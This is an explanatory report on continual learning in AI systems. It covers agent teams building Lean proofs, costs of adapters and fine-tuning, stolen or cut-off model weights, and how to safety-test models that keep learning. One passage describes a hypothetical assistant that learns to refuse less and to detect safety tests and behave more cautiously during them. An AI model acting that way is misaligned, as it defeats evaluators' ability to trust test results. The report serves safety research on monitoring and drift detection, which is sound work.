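*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run that reused part of the first. A team of 1,000 agents received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. It finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first run and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

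The lemmas can't fully explain the result, because the second team was also much larger and ran on an early version of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic would have to run the same team with and without the 47 lemmas to find out how much they helped. The second team also managed without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance, sharing its work through an ordinary database and code repository. The newer model may have been better at keeping track of a large project, and that kind of improvement comes from training.

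Work can also accumulate on a much larger scale. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof took up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom directed dozens of agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

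The agents in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, had to do more than translate the articles. The project had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, and it produced a new result in group theory. In one case, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument and used another route. An exact checker prevented the project from building on the mistake.

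Such work helps more with the next proof when others can easily use it. Most of the Fermat proof is not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib, the main shared library for Lean. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a library of about 16 million lines on the foundations of algebraic geometry. People and agents can import this library into new proofs.

None of these proofs made the models more skilled. Without the library, the same model would have to start again. But other models can use the library too, so someone with an old frozen model could prove more every year as the public libraries grew, even though the model got no better at finding a hard step by itself.

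AI systems have also solved open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. According to Binder, an Anthropic employee worked on that proof with internal Claude models. The proof is impressive evidence of what newer models can do, but it doesn't show how far an older model could get with a better library.

### How errors spread

Gains accumulate so well in Lean because it accepts almost nothing false. Suppose an agent's latest conclusion depends on 20 earlier lessons. If each lesson has a 99% chance of being right, all 20 are right about 82% of the time. At 90% each, this falls to 12%, and at 80% to about 1%.

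An exact checker such as Lean can confirm a proof of a statement that people or agents give it, but not that the statement is useful or means what its author intended. During the Fermat project, agents usually checked whether a statement was true before others tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early.

Test results and benchmark scores can be computed exactly and still be a poor guide, because they cover only part of what people want. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search raised its score from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks it used. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller. With so few tasks, a search that picks the best of many agents will often pick one that scored well partly by luck.

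*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar problem with AlphaEvolve, whose results on held-out data lagged behind the scores it was optimising. The researchers had to work out why before starting a larger run. Hebbar and colleagues warn that a system that adapts both its harness and its weights to one score may do well on that score but fail after a small change to either.

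Human feedback contains more errors, though some of them cancel out. If one person judges a lesson correctly 80% of the time, a majority vote of three such people will be right about 90% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. Shared mistakes don't cancel out. If most users prefer confident answers, collecting more of their reactions will only reinforce the agent's tendency to sound confident. Feedback can also arrive long after the decision that caused it, as with Silver and Sutton's health assistant.

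A model often misses mistakes in its own work for the same reason it made them. An agent that thinks a database lists prices in dollars, when they are in cents, will write a wrong query and then approve it. If asked to check the query ten times, it may approve it every time. The mistake can then enter its notes as an established fact, much as misleading lessons filled ACE's playbook when nobody supplied the correct answers.

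Adding more copies of the same model doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound across a group. A second agent can still help if it checks something specific. On the third day of the Fermat project, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's planned route, and the other agent dropped the plan after checking the objection.

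### Diminishing returns from more copies

By December 2025, Patel expected diminishing returns from his idea of pooling what copies of a model learn. He argued that the first thousand copies of an AI consultant would each learn a lot from their work, but the next thousand would learn less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that all the others had missed.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a useful lesson comes up in one job in every 1,000, and each copy does one job. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the first 1,000 copies encounters the lesson. The second 1,000 copies raise that chance by 23 percentage points, and the third 1,000 by 9. Adding copies continues to uncover rarer lessons for longer, but each of those lessons helps with fewer jobs. One that comes up in one job in a million is useful in only about that share of jobs.

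Research is different because a discovery that one agent makes can be useful everywhere. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had agents work on the same problem and share their findings in a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of k agents succeeded as often as 4k agents working separately, and the advantage grew with k. In another task, a team of four compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best single agent's.

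These results are compatible with Patel's expectation. Separate attempts at one problem have steeply diminishing returns, so a team can beat them by a growing margin even if each new member adds less than the last. But Park and colleagues found that agents working separately may do better than a team when computing power is limited or there is no clear measure of progress.

### Which steps of the open-ended argument survive

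The first two steps of the argument hold up best. Agents learn from their work when they have a reliable way to tell which attempts succeeded, and what they save as code or theorems lasts as long as the files do. The claim that lessons never run out depends on the field. A company's database has a limited number of quirks to learn. Mathematics offers far more to learn, though Binder notes that some of its subfields, such as invariant theory, faded once mathematicians had solved their interesting problems.

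The claim that lessons make further lessons easier to find has the least support. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving for longer because it could also improve the way it made improvements, and the Fermat team proved theorems faster as its stock of them grew. But neither experiment showed r staying at 1 or above on new kinds of task, and both relied on a program to check the results. With such a program, a frozen model could probably go on producing new theorems and software for years. In jobs without one, it would more likely make a quick early gain followed by smaller and smaller ones.

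Zhang and colleagues propose overcoming the limits of the frozen model by letting the agent rewrite its training program and update the model. They did not try this because training such models takes so much computing power.

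## What each method requires and how a changing model can be tested

Keeping notes requires a working model and somewhere to store files. Changing the model's weights also requires access to them, more computer memory, and people who can tell a good update from a bad one. A developer, a paying customer and someone with a downloaded copy therefore have different options.

| Route | Access | Memory on the chips | Feedback | Staff |
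|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated context | A model service | Grows with the context | Results of earlier attempts | One user |
| External memory | A model service | Almost nothing extra | A test or a person to show which lessons are right | One user, or a few people who check the notes |
| Test-time training | The weights | The frozen model plus a small trainable part | The text itself, or a program that scores attempts | Engineers who can run training |
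| Continual fine-tuning of an adapter | The weights, or a service that trains adapters | The frozen model plus a small trainable part | Corrections, examples or many scored attempts | Engineers, and people who test each version |
| Continual fine-tuning of all weights | The weights | About eight times the frozen model | The same, usually in large amounts | A team for data, training, testing and release |

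The entries for staff are estimates based on what companies describe. Jackson and colleagues explain that each five-hour update of Cursor's Composer depends on code in the editor that records users' reactions, on data pipelines and on a fast way to release the new version. Baseten adds that a company with many specialised models has to track their versions, compare them in live use and restore an old one when something breaks.

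### Memory for a model with 100 billion weights

At 2 bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 GB. Fully fine-tuning it usually takes about 1.6 TB. Most of the extra memory holds a more precise copy of the weights and the two running averages per weight kept by Adam, a common form of gradient descent. *ZeRO* (2019) counted 16 bytes per weight in total, and *SlideDP* (2026) uses the same breakdown. An adapter with 0.5% as many weights as the model needs 16 bytes per weight only for its own 500 million weights.

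| What the chips hold | Bytes per trained weight | Full fine-tuning | Adapter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | – | – | 200 GB |
| Weights being trained | 2 | 200 GB | 1 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 200 GB | 1 GB |
| More precise copy of the weights | 4 | 400 GB | 2 GB |
| Adam's running averages | 8 | 800 GB | 4 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,600 GB | 208 GB |

With 80 GB of memory on each chip, full fine-tuning needs at least 20 chips and adapter training needs three, the same number as running the model requires. Both need extra memory for activations, the intermediate results of a training step, which grow with the length of the text and the number of examples in each step.

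Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, but it can take less. *ChunkFT* (2026) introduces a method that trains one chunk of the weights at a time and keeps the extra data needed for training on the chip only for that chunk. With K chunks, it needs 2 + 16/K bytes per weight. A 100-billion-weight model split into 34 chunks, the number used in a test on a much smaller model, would need about 247 GB, not counting activations.

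Adapters save much less computation than memory, because every training example still has to pass through the frozen weights. According to Hugging Face's guide to reproducing Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, training an adapter takes about 67% as much computation as full fine-tuning. In the original research, adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind on datasets too large for their capacity.

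In reinforcement learning, even the smallest adapters matched full fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to how little information each reward provides. An attempt graded only as right or wrong supplies at most one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits. The smallest adapter they tried on an 8-billion-weight model had about 3 million weights, more than enough to store that information.

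*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* finds that models trained with adapters forget less than fully fine-tuned models, but traces the forgetting that remains to strong new patterns that adapter training adds to the weight matrices. If a company keeps training adapters one after another, these patterns could accumulate and cause more forgetting.

### Why separate weights are expensive to serve

To write one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. It can use the same reading for many users' requests at once, which together are called a batch. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, says that serving users one at a time can cost a thousand times as much. With n requests in a batch, a simplified version of his formula for the chip time per token is

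time per token = max(c, w/n + k)

Here c is the time to do one request's calculations, k is the time to read one request's context, and w is the time to read the weights, which is the only one of the three that requests share.

One of Pope's examples is a chip that holds 288 GB and reads 20 TB per second. It would take 10 milliseconds to read the 200 GB model, so a single user would get at most 100 tokens a second. If contexts are short enough to ignore, the chip could serve 300 users at nearly that speed each, because the calculations don't take as long as reading the weights until the batch reaches about 300. If each of those users had a separately fine-tuned model, the company would need 300 such chips.

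Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which makes the best batch size larger. Pope's rule multiplies 300 by the ratio of total weights to weights in use, so a model that used an eighth of its weights for each token would need a batch of about 300 × 8 = 2,400 requests. Patel uses a similar figure to estimate that one person with private weights might get less than a hundredth of the usual efficiency. A large company whose staff and agents send thousands of requests at once could fill its own batches, so he expects fully personalised weights to favour big organisations.

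Adapters ease the problem because the chip can calculate their effect separately:

(W₀ + BA)x = W₀x + B(Ax)

Most of the computation is in W₀x, which uses the same weights for everyone. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) computes that part for many requests in one batch, then adds each user's small correction. It keeps the adapters in the computer's ordinary memory and moves them to the chip when a request needs them, so one chip can serve thousands of adapters. Merging each adapter into the model would require a full copy for every user. For 1,000 users of the 100-billion-weight model, those copies would take up 200 TB, compared with 1.2 TB for one shared model and 1,000 adapters of 1 GB each.

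*Scute* (2026) describes a system that used even smaller adapters, of a few megabytes each, to serve 1,024 customers from a single graphics card.

Vladimir Nesov expects the first methods that companies call continual learning to change perhaps 1% of the weights or fewer, so that batching still works. He thinks adapters could probably do almost as well as methods that update every weight. But he says the whole model could keep changing if many agents worked on one problem for the same user, because their requests could fill a batch.

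### A copy cut off from its developer

Losing contact with the developer would have different effects on a customer, someone who stole a model and someone who downloaded an open-weight model. The comparison below is mostly inferred from what each route requires, rather than drawn from experiments with cut-off models.

Customers of a model service never hold the weights, so if they lose the service, they lose the model. They keep any notes, code and records stored elsewhere and can give them to another model. A provider can also withdraw fine-tuning while continuing to serve its customers. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used its self-serve fine-tuning lost access to it in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Their fine-tuned models will stop working when OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.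 Tessl (2026) reports that Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini, and Amazon of Claude.

Someone with downloaded weights can use every method, provided they have enough chips. Someone who stole the weights could do the same, but would have to hide the operation and might not have the developer's harness. Three 80 GB chips would be enough to run a model with 100 billion weights and keep notes, and slightly more memory would allow adapter training. Frontier models may need far more memory.

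The main thing such holders lack is data. Cursor uses billions of tokens of user interactions for each update, and a thief can't openly recruit millions of users. Practice environments could replace some of that feedback, but they are difficult to build. Federico Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor's environments have to imitate a user's computer as closely as possible. A cut-off holder also probably lacks the original training data, which would help prevent forgetting, and won't receive the developer's next base model.

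Cursor's history suggests that some of these gaps come from a lack of money and customers. The company built Composer on an open model, using outside infrastructure and feedback from its users. A smaller group without users could still train on tasks that a program can check, such as software repair or formal proofs. Its model would probably improve most on those tasks and in its knowledge of the group's own setting. Falling behind new base models is harder to avoid, though anyone using an open-weight model can switch to a newer one and keep the notes.

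### Safety tests of a model that keeps learning

A safety test describes the version of a model that the testers had. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that the results gradually go out of date if the model learns from its users. If the weights are frozen, the results stay valid until the developer releases another version.

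Barez imagines a coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from its users for six months. By helping security researchers with legitimate work, it becomes better at exploiting software flaws. Users who object to its refusals usually turn out to have good reasons, so it learns to refuse less. It might also learn to recognise the style of safety tests and behave more cautiously during them. None of these changes requires an attacker. What the model learned about refusing dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, so catastrophic forgetting could erase it.

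These scenarios are invented, but there is some evidence for the danger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. Barez thinks continual learning in frontier models is still some way off. Composer is an intermediate case. Cursor tests each version before releasing it, but five hours is only enough time for automated tests, not for weeks of probing by outside experts.

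Retesting everything after each update would quickly become impossible. In the keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan (2026) considers a future in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model and updates it every minute, which would produce 500 × 1,440 = 720,000 versions a day. Repeated testing could also spoil the tests, because a model that learns from everything it encounters might adapt to them.

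Chan suggests two methods that might still help: classifiers that monitor a model's activity during use, and metamorphic tests, which check relationships that should hold even when the right answers change. For example, a self-driving car should obey the traffic laws equally well by day and by night, whatever those laws are. Researchers had not yet applied either method to continual learning, and Chan doubts they would be enough. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that safety classifiers based on a model's embeddings could fail badly when those embeddings shifted by only 1–2%, and recommends retraining the classifiers with every model update.

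Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose testing how a system changes as well as how it behaves at release. Evaluators would run copies of the system through long series of simulated interactions, pausing their learning at intervals to test them. They would use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy's behaviour will change, and the developer could pause or reverse the copy's learning if the monitor predicted problems. This might fail if tiny differences in experience lead to very different behaviour. A rare series of inputs could also push a system into a state that the simulations never reached.

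### How often to test

Patel argues that governments should not base regulation on the moment between training and release, because that moment may stop being meaningful. If they want safety evaluations, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections of AI companies. Such inspections could detect slow changes, but a model updated every five hours goes through 144 versions in 30 days. The drift bounds Barez proposes would help, because the developer would measure how far the model had moved from the version that passed, and too large a change would trigger new tests.

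A simple measure of change is available. *RADE* (2026) recommends giving consecutive versions the same requests and counting how often the outcome differs, for example because one version refuses and the other answers:

D = probability that version t and version t + 1 give different outcomes

If 12 of 1,000 outcomes change, D, the share of outcomes that change, is 1.2%, and testers can examine those 12 requests. D counts improvements as well as harmful changes, and it misses a harmful change in an answer's content if both versions answer the request. If each of 100 updates changes only 0.1% of outcomes, the total change could reach 10%, so testers should also compare the latest version with the one they originally approved.

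Small differences between versions of a model may just be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument* gives the example of a model whose rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 questions per version, that is an increase from 4 bad answers to 9. If the two versions were equally safe, 13 bad answers would split at least that unevenly about 27% of the time. The instrument therefore includes a test that compares two samples from the same model, to show how large a difference can arise by chance.

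In February 2026, Amodei suggested to Ross Douthat that developers might make AI systems safe by not giving them continual learning at all. Today's agents meet millions of situations with the same fixed weights, which he said makes alignment easier. He thought an international agreement not to develop continual learning was at least conceivable, though he was very sceptical.

If long contexts and notes are enough, as Amodei believes, such an agreement would mean giving up little. If Patel is right, it would mean giving up AI that can do whole jobs, and companies would have a strong reason to break it. The agreement would also be hard to enforce against people who already have the weights. Fixed weights also wouldn't keep behaviour constant, because context and notes affect it too. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that long conversations can already weaken a model's refusals.

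### Reading and undoing what a system has learned

Notes have a large advantage when something goes wrong, because people can inspect and correct them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a system that stores memories as files and logs which agent and session each one came from. A developer can restore an earlier version, remove sensitive content from the history, or give agents read-only access to a shared store. If an agent has recorded that users who mention security work are always telling the truth, someone can find that sentence and delete it.

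With weight updates, the same belief might be spread over millions of numbers that also affect other behaviour, and Barez notes that researchers can't yet reliably remove such a pattern. The developer can go back to a saved copy and lose everything the model has learned since, but only if they know when the problem began and kept a copy from before then. If the 100-billion-weight model were updated every five hours, a month of saved versions would take up about 29 TB as full copies, or 144 GB if the developer saved only adapters.

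Readable notes can still be dangerous. An agent may collect more notes than anyone has time to read, and a note that looks harmless may lead to bad behaviour when combined with others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, warns that agents sharing a memory could pass on bad goals through it, and that text files are easier to copy than weights. Testing an agent with months of memories is also difficult, because evaluators would have to invent a long, believable history for it before release. But the post describes learning as much more dangerous when the updates are unreadable and nothing limits how far they can move a model from the tested version.

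Barez hopes that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, will eventually make weight updates easier to inspect. If researchers knew which internal features made a model refuse dangerous requests, they could check after every update that those features still worked, and might notice damage before the model's behaviour changed. Mature methods for tracking such features through training do not exist yet, and they would require access to the model's internals, which customers and most outside evaluators of closed models lack.
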